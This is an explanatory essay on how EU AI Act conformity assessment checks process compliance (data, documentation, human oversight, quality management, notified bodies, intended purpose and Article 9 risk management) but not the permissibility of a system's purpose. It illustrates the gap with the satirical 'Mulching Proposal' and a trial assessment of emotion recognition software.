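# How AI conformity assessment separates process compliance from permissibility of purpose

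## What a certificate can say about an AI system

Conformity assessment shows whether something meets requirements written down beforehand. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) uses the EU definition, which covers products, processes, services, systems, persons and organisations. Certification is a narrower term for an independent body's written statement that the requirements are met. A developer's own declaration is not certification in this sense, although EU law often accepts such a declaration.

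Europe has long used conformity assessment for toys, lifts and pressure vessels, and governments and companies now apply it to artificial intelligence. An assessor can report whether a hiring tool's documentation is complete, whether its developer tested it for bias, and whether a human can override it. These are matters of process compliance, which means meeting requirements on how a developer builds, documents, tests and manages a system. The assessor's requirements do not usually cover permissibility of purpose, which is whether it is acceptable, in law or ethics, to use a system for its purpose at all, such as whether anyone ought to pick staff with software.

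### The mulching paper

*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) is a satire that illustrates the gap between process compliance and permissibility of purpose. Its narrators are researchers helping a fictional multinational, Logan-Nolan Industries, which renders old people into a nutrient slurry and sells it as substitute hash browns, bananas and butter. The company has run short of volunteers, so it has built software that scores people's social connections from their social media and communications data. A computer vision system then checks photographs of the low scorers for anyone who looks over 60, and patrolling drones collect them. Focus groups reacted badly, and the researchers offer to fix the system with a framework then popular in their field, under which an ethical system is fair, accountable and transparent.

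The researchers start with fairness, using 900 photographs of employees and their relatives. The algorithm selects 44.6% of white men who are not transgender and 1.1% of white non-binary people, which the researchers call unacceptable. The engineers add data on 3,000 more people, particularly women, trans people and people of colour, and on the second run the rate for every group is between 41.2% and 56.9%. The rate for white men who are not transgender is unchanged, but every other rate has risen, so the fairer algorithm sends far more people to the processing centre. The unweighted average across the thirty groups in the paper's tables rises from 9% to about 50%.

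The researchers find that people have no way to complain, so for accountability they add a ten-second window in which a person can tell the drone it has made a mistake and speak to a human operator. Afterwards, the family receives the serial numbers of any food containing their relative and has 30 days to appeal. If the family wins, the company supplies a replacement elderly person at a discount. For transparency, the drone lists the variables behind its decision, such as the number of Facebook friends and birthday cards from relatives, with the person's score on each. The company also puts up warning signs, opens a website where people can test their own photographs, and promises not to sue outside auditors.

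None of the three checks covered whether the company may kill people for food. The accountability check comes nearest, but it provides only for errors, where the system takes someone who only looks old, or someone who has plenty of friends but little presence online. Those are harms from malfunction, done when a system errs or fails. Killing a lonely 75-year-old whom the system has identified correctly is harm from correct operation, done when a system works as intended, and the appeals procedure does not help that person. In their discussion section, still in character, Keyes and colleagues write that "sometimes the problem is not how the sausage gets made," and concede that their method treats moral trouble as something that better data and better deployment will cure.

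The paper is a satire, so it is not evidence of how real auditors behave, and critics can fairly complain that it is rigged. It defines accountability as a system being answerable to the people subject to it. Ten seconds with a drone makes a mockery of that definition, and a serious auditor would have failed the system. The complaint is partly right, but it reaches the correct verdict by reading a judgement about killing into the word "accountable". Someone has to write that judgement into the requirements, because an assessor given a definition without it has no authority to add it. The paper therefore supports a fairly narrow claim, that checks on how a system works will let any purpose through unless someone has written a limit on purpose into them.

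Seven years later, Keyes and Hutson returned to the joke with new co-authors in *Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026), which moves the mulching to large language models and adds a certificate. Their test suite of 4,000 scenarios scores, among other things, whether the model cites the correct section of a community's "constitution" while it mulches. They note that the suite "does not measure moral correctness; however, it is widely used." A model with no critical findings gets a badge that carries the word "Aligned" and a reference to ISO 9001, a real standard for how organisations manage quality.

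### Four questions

Part of what makes that badge funny is that it could mean almost anything. A customer might take it as a yes to any of these:

1. Is the organisation well run?
2. Does the product meet its requirements?
3. Does the product do what its maker claims?
4. Should anyone use it for this at all?

A management system certificate applies to an organisation, not to the products it sells. The auditor examines the organisation's policies, responsibilities, records and how it corrects its mistakes. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023 by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, sets management system requirements for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. A company can hire an independent body to audit and certify it against the standard. In the United States, the usual reference is the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that the National Institute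 of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023 under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. NIST does not certify anyone against the framework, so a company that claims to follow it is relying on its own judgement or that of an auditor it has chosen.

Product assessment determines whether a product meets its requirements. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets the requirements for high-risk systems, which are those in the product or use categories it lists. *Article 3* of the Act defines conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils these requirements.

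A performance test shows whether an AI system does what its provider claims. Article 3 of the Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. By the Act's definition, the Logan-Nolan drones perform well if they reliably find and collect lonely old people, so a higher score means more harm.

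Legislatures and licensing authorities decide whether anyone should use the system for this purpose at all. A legislature can ban the use or require an authority's permission before anyone begins. These bodies can weigh the benefits of a use against the harm it does to people, and voters or courts can hold them to account for the outcome. A certifier has a list of requirements and, usually, a contract with the company it assesses. Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's national accreditation body, note that scholars already criticise the AI Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies with such contracts. Letting those bodies judge purpose as well would make that criticism more serious.

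Any of the four answers can differ from the others. For example, a firm with exemplary records can sell a useless product, and a cancer-screening tool with an admirable purpose can fail every test. Certificates are awkward to rely on when three of the answers are truthfully yes and the other is no.

### How the EU regulates products

The AI Act takes its method from EU product law. EU legislators once wrote technical detail into the laws themselves, sometimes hundreds of requirements at a time. *Free movement of goods* (2024), by the employers' federation BusinessEurope, calls that system rigid and cumbersome, and the legislators evidently agreed, because they replaced it with the "New Approach". Under the New Approach and the New Legislative Framework that succeeded it in 2008, the law sets only essential requirements, which are the results a product must achieve.

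Standards then fill in the detail. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write them, and a standard becomes harmonised once the EU's Official Journal cites it. A maker who follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to have met the requirements it covers. For the AI Act, this work is behind schedule. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing note last updated in October 2026, records that the Commission made its request in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard had come out. It deals with quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, so it concerns how the firm is run. Standards for the systems themselves are still in preparation.

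Next, either the maker or a notified body assesses the product, depending on the law and the risk. A notified body is an independent organisation that a state has designated to carry out these assessments. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, the maker will do the assessment alone. The maker then affixes the CE marking, which is its own statement that the product conforms, though it is easy to mistake for official approval.

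Finally, market surveillance authorities can restrict or withdraw products already on sale, but they check few of them. Ashton (2026), in *European product act*, a paper for members of the European Parliament, reports that authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 the year before, and that the Commission considers market surveillance "insufficient". Customs checks fell from 203 per million imports in 2022 to 82 in 2024 because the number of parcels grew so fast. When authorities examined toys and small electronic devices from four large online marketplaces in spring 2025, they found that 55% broke the rules, and laboratory testing put the share of dangerous products at 84%. The authorities had chosen goods they suspected, so these figures do not describe the average product, and none of the figures here concerns AI. They are still a reason for caution about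 a system in which makers mostly vouch for their own products and authorities check them later.

Legislators consider purpose at the start of this sequence, if at all, when they decide what sort of product they are regulating. The European Commission's *New legislative framework* page lists thirty pieces of legislation that follow the common template, including the AI Act and the laws on toys, lifts and civil explosives. Lift inspectors don't need to consider whether people should ride in lifts. Even explosives have a fairly short list of civilian uses, which legislators could accept before writing rules for safe manufacture. AI systems have no such short list, and the same underlying software can sort holiday photographs or job applicants.

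Both business and consumer groups seem to recognise the difficulty. Ashton reports that BusinessEurope wants the Commission to vet draft laws and standards requests early, partly to keep political issues away from standards committees. ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, wants to replace the present system with a permanent Commission body that could assess standards against fundamental rights. These remedies are very different, but neither would leave such questions to the existing committees.

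### The AI Act's tiers and dates

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview divides AI systems into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. The high level has two branches with different starting dates, and the table shows them separately.

| Level of risk | Examples | What the Act does | Conformity assessment | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring; emotion recognition at work | Bans nine practices | None, since the practice is illegal | 2 February 2025 for eight; 2 December 2026 for the ninth |
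| High: listed uses | CV sorting; credit scoring; exam marking | Sets detailed requirements | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| High: AI in regulated products | Safety components in robot-assisted surgery | Sets detailed requirements | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| Limited | Chatbots; image generators | Requires disclosure | None | 2 August 2026, with some extra time for older generators |
| Minimal or none | Spam filters | Sets no specific requirements | None | – |

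Only high-risk systems go through conformity assessment, so legislators made most of the Act's judgements about purpose when they decided which uses to forbid and which to allow on conditions. Assessors work from those decisions. Logan-Nolan might violate the ban on social scoring because it ranks people by their connections, and homicide law would cover the rest of its business. Real disputes tend to be about uses that no law forbids but many people object to.

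The dates in the table come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Under the Act as first passed, all the rules would have applied by 2 August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules because, according to its recitals, the standards, national authorities and assessment arrangements were behind schedule. Systems already on the market before the new dates are mostly exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

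Because of the delay, the bans, which depend on a system's purpose, took effect 34 months before the first assessments become compulsory. As of December 2026, the AI Act does not yet require a company that sells hiring software to put it through a conformity assessment. If the company shows its customers an AI certificate, it probably got the certificate voluntarily, and the certificate may well cover the company rather than the software.

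## What an AI Act conformity assessment checks

Suppose a company sells software that infers from people's faces at film test screenings whether they are frightened, surprised or calm. The AI Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical and safety reasons, and classifies it as high-risk elsewhere. From 2 December 2027, the company will have to complete a conformity assessment before putting a new product like this on the EU market.

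Articles 9 to 15 of the Act set requirements for the system, and Article 17 sets requirements for the provider's quality management. Recital 37 of the Digital Omnibus lists risks that these requirements address: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, attacks by outsiders and a lack of transparency. An engineer could in principle fix each of these defects without changing the system's purpose. The list is not exhaustive, though, and Article 9 also requires the provider to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights to an acceptable level, which leaves more room for judgement.

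### The evidence for each requirement

Article 10 covers data. The company has to document where its photographs of faces came from, how it labelled them and how it looked for bias. The data must be relevant to the intended purpose and sufficiently representative of the people on whom customers will use the system. The system fails if audiences are mixed and the photographs mostly show white adults under forty, or if nobody checked whether the photographs were representative. A company needs to know people's ethnicity to compare error rates between ethnic groups, so Article 4a, added by the Omnibus, lets providers process sensitive data for this purpose under strict conditions. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias.

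Article 10 also requires the company to set out its assumptions about what the data measure. For the screening software, one assumption is that a photograph labelled "frightened" shows a frightened person. The Act does not specify how much evidence this assumption needs.

An assessor will spend most of the time on the technical documentation required by Article 11. It describes the system's purpose and design, including what the developers optimised it to do, and contains dated and signed test reports. A system fails the assessment if this documentation is missing or outdated, even if the software works well. Under the Omnibus, smaller companies can use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

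Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically while it runs, so the company produces a description of the logging and some sample logs. The logs are inadequate if a studio complains that the software labelled an audience as terrified during a comedy and nobody can use them to reconstruct what happened.

Article 13 requires the company to give its customers instructions that state the system's accuracy, its known limits and, where appropriate, its performance on particular groups. A company that knows its software misreads older faces and leaves this out does not comply. The instructions are for the studio. Article 50 separately requires deployers to inform the people in the seats about the system, but the conformity assessment does not cover that duty.

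Article 14 requires human oversight. The people operating the system must be able to understand its output, stay aware that they may trust it too much, override it and stop it. The company can show this with interface designs and user tests. The system fails this check if, for example, operators see only a score that they cannot interpret. Operators must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation. This is the closest Articles 10 to 15 come to providing a way to refuse a use, but the assessor checks only that operators have the option.

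Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The company reports the results of its tests, which should include poor conditions, such as a dark cinema, and deliberate attacks, such as tampering with the training data. The Act sets no minimum score. A system that is right 70% of the time may be good enough for comparing two cuts of a film but far too unreliable for more serious uses. The clearest failures are therefore systems that perform worse than the company has declared.

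Nearly all of this evidence comes from the company itself, which is one reason the assessment examines how the company works. Article 17 lists thirteen aspects of a quality management system, including design control, data management, monitoring after sale, incident reporting and a statement of who is responsible for what. The company provides its written procedures and records showing that staff follow them. An incident procedure with nobody in charge of it would not meet the requirements. The Omnibus lets small and medium-sized companies meet some of these requirements in a simplified way, which the Act originally allowed only for microenterprises.

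Nothing in Articles 10 to 15 or Article 17 requires the company to explain why a studio should read its audience's faces.

### Who does the checking

Article 43 assigns a procedure to each kind of high-risk system. The table gives the routes as they stand since the Omnibus.

| Type of system | Procedure | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, including emotion recognition, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | Annex VI or Annex VII, as the provider chooses | The provider or a notified body |
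| Biometrics without full use of such standards | Annex VII | A notified body |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and exam marking | Annex VI | The provider |
| AI in regulated products, such as toys, lifts and medical devices | The procedure in the law on that product, plus the AI Act's requirements | Usually a notified body, sometimes the manufacturer |
| AI in machinery | The Machinery Regulation, to which the Commission must add AI requirements that apply by 2 August 2028 | Depends on the type of machine |

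The internal control procedure in Annex VI has three steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. It examines its own technical documentation against the requirements for the system. It then verifies that the design process and the arrangements for monitoring after sale match the documentation. No outsider takes part, even for tools meant for police, border authorities or courts, unless those tools are biometric. Jacobs and colleagues point out that Annex VI has no equivalent of the follow-up audits in Annex VII, so the provider assesses its quality management only once. However, a substantial modification to the system requires a new assessment.

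The screening software is biometric, so its maker may assess itself only if it has applied harmonised standards, or the "common specifications" that the Commission can issue in their place, for all the requirements on the system. Those standards don't exist yet, so if the high-risk rules applied today, the company would have to go to a notified body. Once the standards are finished, the company will be able to follow them and assess itself instead, which will probably reduce outside scrutiny of emotion recognition.

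Annex VII, as reproduced in Springlex's *Annex 7*, requires the company to declare that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient one. The notified body assesses the quality management system against Article 17 and examines the technical documentation. It can access the training and test data, ask for more evidence, and run its own tests if the company's do not satisfy it. As a last resort, it can inspect the trained model. If the training data are at fault, the company has to retrain the system before reapplying. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate valid for up to four years and audits the company periodically.

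There are two exceptions for biometrics. When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority replaces the notified body. If the company built its software on its own general-purpose AI model, the Omnibus generally makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for any outside assessment. A notified body will still do the work on the Commission's behalf, and the company will pay it directly.

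### Regulated products after the Omnibus

For AI in regulated products, the procedure depends on the product. EU law has eight standard procedures, called modules and labelled A to H, most with variants, and legislators choose among them for each type of product. Under module B, for example, a notified body examines a specimen of the product, and under module C the manufacturer alone ensures that the rest match it. Jacobs and colleagues mapped the modules across the product laws that the AI Act lists and found that Annex VII most resembles module H1, which is available for very few products, including lifts.

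The main objection to these conformity assessment modules is that legislators chose them for physical products. Examining a specimen works well if every copy behaves like it, but some AI systems change as they learn, and others behave in ways that nobody can predict from an inspection. An assessor therefore needs to know how the company handles unexpected behaviour. Under the original AI Act, a notified body had to examine the AI system's documentation but did not have to assess the company's quality management unless the product law already required this. The Commission's Omnibus proposal added quality management but dropped the documentation checks, so a product assessed under module H could have passed without anyone testing its AI.

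The final text largely resolves the objection Jacobs and colleagues raised to that proposal. Article 43(3), as amended by the European Union, requires both the documentation checks and an assessment of quality management, with follow-up audits. Their map also needs correcting because machinery no longer belongs in this group, and a product that is also a listed use, such as a medical device that recognises emotions, now follows the product procedure. The Commission must also specify by August 2027 where a product law already gives equal protection, so that manufacturers can skip the overlapping AI requirements.

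Some manufacturers will still avoid a notified body. Certain product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards, and it keeps that option if it also follows standards that cover all the AI requirements. Jacobs and colleagues had argued that such products should count as high-risk even though the manufacturer can assess them itself. A literal reading of the original Act suggested that they should not, but the new wording makes sense only under Jacobs and colleagues' interpretation.

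### Standards and notified bodies in late 2026

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas in which the Commission has asked for standards, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The only harmonised standard so far is EN 18286, on quality management. Its draft, prEN 18286, came out on 30 October 2025. In *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, the law firm CMS describes how the draft turns Article 17 into controls that a company can implement and audit. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the standards bodies adopted the final version on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October.

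The presumption of conformity under EN 18286 covers only a company's quality management, not the data, accuracy or oversight of the system it sells. Where the presumption applies, an authority that disagrees must prove its case. The claim that "This standard changes everything" in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the announcement by the bodies that wrote the standard, is an exaggeration for now. The cybersecurity standard for AI systems was still a draft in July 2026, as iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) shows.

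The Act leaves open what counts as "appropriate" accuracy or "sufficiently representative" data, so the committees writing the remaining standards have a good deal of discretion. Outsiders have trouble following how the committees use it. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission on 27 November 2026 to make the standard-setting process more transparent.

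Notified bodies are also at an early stage. National authorities have to specify which kinds of AI system each body may assess, and the European Union supplied the codes for this only in July 2026, with the Omnibus. Emotion recognition has its own code, AIB 0203. Other codes cover the underlying technology, so authorities can distinguish bodies with expertise in image analysis from those with expertise in audio.

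Bodies that already assess regulated products can assess the AI in those products for now if their existing designation shows that they meet certain requirements, including some on competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The Omnibus has no such interim arrangement for biometric software, so the screening company will need a body that a national authority has designated under the AI Act itself.

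### A trial run on an art installation

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) describes a trial assessment by researchers in Austria. They assessed the facial emotion recognition in RIOT, an art installation that uses a webcam to watch the viewer and changes the film according to the viewer's apparent emotions. They used an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue works like a long questionnaire and covers six dimensions: fairness, reliability, transparency, autonomy and control, safety and security, and data protection. The researchers assessed only reliability and fairness, partly because they ran short of time.

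The developers of the original software had stopped working on it, so the researchers rebuilt it, looked for faults, improved it and assessed it again. The model classifies faces as showing anger, fear, calm or surprise.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Confidence in its predictions | About 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy of its predictions | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy for women and men | Not measured | 69.78% and 66.22% |
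| Accuracy for white, Asian and Black people | Not measured | Nearly 70%, 67% and 62% |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 and over | Not measured | 45.61% |

The most useful finding was that the first version had very low confidence in its answers. It chose among four emotions and gave its top answer a probability of about 27%, when an even split would give each 25%. Its entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability across the options, was 1.38, close to the maximum for four options, the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.386. The model was still right more than half the time, so anyone who read only the accuracy figure in the documentation would have missed the problem. Autischer and colleagues take this as a reason to test systems as well as review their documentation.

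They then enlarged the model from about 1,700 parameters to more than 300,000, added a third set of photographs, and trained it on simulated head coverings, dim light and blur. Accuracy rose to 68%, above their minimum of 60%. The two accuracy figures are not quite comparable, because the earlier one comes from validation images and the later one from a test set with a different mix of photographs. If the new accuracy and the new confidence of 78.7% cover the same images, the model is overconfident, though the researchers count the increase in confidence as a gain.

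The fairness results have no earlier baseline because the original photographs came without information on race, gender or age. The researchers added this information with FairFace, a model that estimates it from faces, so their results depend partly on those estimates. They judged the gaps between groups acceptable, which is hard to reconcile with the result for people aged 70 and over, more than 22 percentage points below the result for younger people. They acknowledge this gap as a limitation. They could not find more photographs of older people, who are not the installation's main audience, and they write that the gap would have to be fixed before the system could be certified for other uses.

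Autischer and colleagues conclude that the system meets the catalogue's criteria on the two dimensions, but they say this does not establish compliance with the AI Act. They were assessing their own system, and the catalogue is not a harmonised standard. A provider would still need a quality management system, full technical documentation, monitoring after sale and the formal assessment. It would also have to determine whether the Act bans the use, which the researchers list as a legal task separate from the catalogue assessment.

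The exercise did not test whether faces are a valid guide to emotions. The accuracy figures show how often the model agreed with the labels on photographs. If a labeller mistook concentration for anger, the model was counted as correct when it made the same mistake. The researchers also did not assess whether it is acceptable to read visitors' emotions. Perhaps few people would object in an art gallery, where they have chosen to stand in front of the webcam.

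A full assessment under the AI Act could go further on validity. Article 10 requires the provider to state what its data are supposed to measure, and a notified body could object that there is no good evidence that the labels measure emotion. Recital 44 of the Act gives this objection some support, because it mentions serious concerns about the scientific basis of emotion recognition systems. If the company did its own assessment, it would have to raise the objection to its own system.

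Acceptability is harder to assess. If the screening software read emotions perfectly but audiences hated it, the notified body would have no requirement under which to refuse the certificate, except perhaps Article 9's test of acceptable risk.

### What the declaration and CE marking assert

If the screening software passes, the company signs an EU declaration of conformity and keeps it for ten years. The declaration identifies the system and states, on the company's sole responsibility, that it conforms to the AI Act. It also lists the standards the company used and gives the details of any notified body and certificate. The company then registers the system in an EU database and adds the CE marking, which can be digital for software. If a notified body took part in the procedure, its number follows the marking.

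Article 3 of the Act defines the marking as the provider's indication that the system conforms to the high-risk requirements and to any other EU product laws that provide for the marking. The *Blue Guide* (2022), the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, describes the marking similarly for products in general. If the provider carried out the assessment itself, it may be that nobody outside the company has examined the software. Jacobs and colleagues warn providers that the marking does not protect them from product liability, because a system can pass its assessment and still fall short of mandatory safety requirements.

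If the system processes personal data, the company must also state in the declaration that the system complies with EU data protection law. That law does deal with purpose, since it requires a legal basis for using the data and a specified, legitimate reason for collecting them. But neither Annex VI nor Annex VII includes a check on the company's statement, so a false one may go unnoticed until a regulator or court investigates.

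Under Recital 63 of the AI Act, classifying a system as high-risk does not indicate that its use is lawful under other EU law, or under national law that is compatible with EU law. The recital's examples are data protection and the rules on polygraphs and other tools for detecting people's emotional state. Recitals are not binding in themselves, but courts use them to interpret the law. If a member state validly restricts tools that detect emotions, a studio there could break the law by using the screening software, even if the software has a complete file, a current certificate and a CE marking.

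## How the provider's stated purpose shapes the assessment

The provider of the film-screening software has to state the software's intended purpose before anyone assesses it. Under the definition in *Article 3* of the AI Act, the provider describes this purpose in its own words, including the context and conditions of use.

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's intended purpose matters both for deciding whether it is high-risk and for checking it against the requirements. For example, a company that offers its software for adult audiences in dark cinemas needs photographs of adults in poor light, and if it adds children's films, it needs photographs of children too. A company can therefore make its assessment easier by stating a narrower purpose. The definition of intended purpose does not require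 the purpose to be worthwhile.

### The maker's word in product law

EU product law relied on makers' stated purposes long before the AI Act. The leading case, *Brain Products v BioSemi* (C-219/11), concerned a device that records electrical activity in the brain. Brain Products, a competitor, asked the German courts to stop BioSemi from selling the device without certifying it as a medical device. BioSemi said it did not intend the device for medical use. In November 2012 the EU Court of Justice ruled that equipment for investigating how the body works is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. The court noted that many sports products also measure how organs function, and saw no reason to require medical certification for them.

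Classifying a product by its stated purpose is sensible for a jogger's heart-rate monitor, but it also lets a maker avoid some rules by describing its product differently. Legislators have sometimes guarded against this. When the European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026, it clarified that software has a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger. But software also counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, whatever the provider intended. A new ban on software that makes sexual images of people without their consent also covers systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards, even if the provider did not intend this.

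For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, the main safeguard is the duty to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. Such misuse is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. For example, a studio manager might point the webcam at employees during a meeting, which would break the ban on emotion recognition at work. The company should anticipate this and could warn against it or make the software harder to use outside a cinema. It does not have to show that the software works well on employees, because analysing them is not the software's intended purpose.

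### Uses the Act accepts on conditions

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas. The table gives examples, along with related uses that the list expressly leaves out.

| Area | Examples of listed uses | Related use left out |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Emotion recognition | Confirming that people are who they claim to be |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in the water supply | – |
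| Education | Detecting cheating in exams | – |
| Employment | Targeting job advertisements; deciding on dismissals | – |
| Essential services | Assessing benefit claims; scoring credit | Detecting financial fraud |
| Law enforcement | Polygraphs; evaluating evidence | – |
| Migration and borders | Helping to examine asylum applications | Verifying travel documents |
| Justice and democracy | Helping judges research the law; influencing how people vote | Organising campaign logistics |

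The provider's stated purpose can determine whether the EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment, even when the software is similar. A model sold to banks for scoring their customers' credit is a high-risk system and requires an assessment, but a similar model sold for detecting fraud does not.

Annex III in effect lists purposes that legislators have accepted on conditions. The most surprising is probably influencing how people vote. If such software avoids the manipulative techniques that Article 5 bans, its maker can check the data, confirm that operators can override the system, and add the CE marking.

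Other laws can still forbid a listed use, as Recital 63 makes clear. The headings for law enforcement and migration likewise cover systems only "in so far as their use is permitted" under EU or national law.

Providers have some say in whether the high-risk requirements apply to their systems. Under Article 6(3), the provider of a listed system can skip these requirements if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk. The provider must still document its reasoning and register the system, although the Omnibus has simplified registration. Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act*, argue that this exemption undermines the legal certainty that a list is supposed to provide.

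The Commission can add uses to the list or remove them, but only legislators can add a whole new area.

### When a customer changes the purpose

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which gives the rule as amended in July 2026, a customer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

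The third is easy to do by accident. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives the example of an employee who screens CVs with Microsoft's Copilot, although Microsoft's terms forbid it. The employer might then have to complete a conformity assessment like any other provider of hiring software. If it failed to meet a provider's obligations, it could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, calls these provisions a "massive time bomb" because a company could become a provider without realising it. Article 25 does not specify whether one employee's misuse is enough.

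The original provider normally has to help the new one. The Omnibus specifies that this includes handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and giving access for testing. But the original provider doesn't have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. In the Copilot example, the employer would then have to assess the system without Microsoft's documents, which is probably impossible. A software company's terms may therefore rule out a purpose more effectively than an assessor could, although the company can change those terms at any time.

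Article 25 is less clear about systems that are already high-risk. Suppose a department store buys the screening software and uses it on shoppers. Emotion recognition is high-risk in both settings, so the third rule does not apply. The Act's definition of a substantial modification includes changes to a system that alter the purpose for which its provider assessed it, but the store has changed the purpose without changing the software. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think tank report, notes that the Commission's AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain.

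### Systems with no particular purpose

Assessing a system against its intended purpose works best when the system does one thing. A chatbot can write recipes, mark essays or rank job applicants, and nobody can judge whether its accuracy is "appropriate" without knowing which use is intended. If its purpose included every high-risk use listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, its provider would have to show that it was good enough for asylum cases as well as exams.

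Before the Commission published its guidelines, lawyers disagreed about how to treat such systems. In the CEE Legal Matters article, Dessislava Savova of Clifford Chance suggests that a provider could distinguish between designing a system for a high-risk use and failing to prevent that use. This interpretation would shift most of the responsibility to customers.

The European Commission's draft of May 2026 is stricter. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses become part of the system's intended purpose, particularly if they are feasible and foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service does not help if the advertising promotes the excluded use.

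The Commission's draft guidelines are not binding, and they seem to go further than *Brain Products*. BioSemi's equipment could presumably have been useful to doctors, yet the court based its decision on the maker's intention. The Commission would infer an intention from a provider's silence if the product is general enough. A provider that objects may well ask the court to apply the approach it took in *Brain Products*.

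The effect of a foreseeable use also depends on the product. If customers are likely to use single-purpose software in a way its provider never mentioned, that use counts as misuse, and the provider must consider its risks. With a general chatbot, such a use may instead become part of the chatbot's purpose and make the whole system high-risk.

Some providers have responded by forbidding high-risk uses in their licences, and Victoria Hordern of Taylor Wessing expects they may compete on what they allow. Suppose a provider lets a few valuable clients use its chatbot to screen CVs but forbids everyone else from doing so. Either the whole chatbot is high-risk, or those clients legally have a different system. The second answer seems more proportionate, but it means identical software can legally be two systems because of a clause in a contract.

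### Article 9 step by step

Once the provider has settled on a purpose, it has to manage the risks. In *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, which analyzes the Act as first proposed, Schuett calls Article 9 the key provision on risk management. The article requires a process that continues throughout the system's life.

The provider first identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when customers use the system as intended. Under the Act, risk means the probability of harm combined with its severity. The provider then estimates and evaluates these risks, along with those from foreseeable misuse, and later adds any risks it finds by monitoring the system after sale.

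Next, the provider reduces the risks in the order given in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 9*. It should eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for those it cannot eliminate, and finally give customers information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk, known as residual risk, must be acceptable both for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

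The screening company might first consider misreadings, such as when the software mistakes grief for boredom and leads a director to cut the best scene. It should also consider harm from correct readings, since a viewer whom the film has reminded of a bereavement may not want the studio to know. The company could make this harm less likely by deleting the images immediately and reporting only totals for the whole audience. Article 9 therefore covers some harm from correct operation, so conformity assessment is more than a search for faults. Some viewers will still object to a machine reading their faces at all, and only removing that function would satisfy them.

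### Whether a system can fail because of its function

The best argument against separating process compliance from permissibility of purpose builds on these viewers' objection. If a system's function itself violates rights, the harm is certain whenever the system works, and the provider cannot remove it without removing the function. If that residual risk can never be acceptable, no such system can pass its assessment, so Article 9 is also a test of purpose.

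The first difficulty is Article 9(3), which limits the article to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or technical information. Smuha and Yeung point out that this could mean either that a provider may ignore any risk it cannot reduce in these ways, or that it may not sell the system if such a risk is unacceptable. The wording favours the first, more lenient interpretation, because the limit applies to all the risks "referred to in this Article", which presumably include residual risks. Smuha and Yeung find support for the stricter interpretation in the legislators' aims. It would be odd if a law meant to protect fundamental rights let providers disregard the worst threats to them. Courts are unlikely to settle the matter before the high-risk rules apply.

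Another difficulty is that legislators listed emotion recognition in Annex III and wrote detailed requirements for it, so they must have expected some of these systems to pass. If Article 9 excluded all of them, the listing would be pointless.

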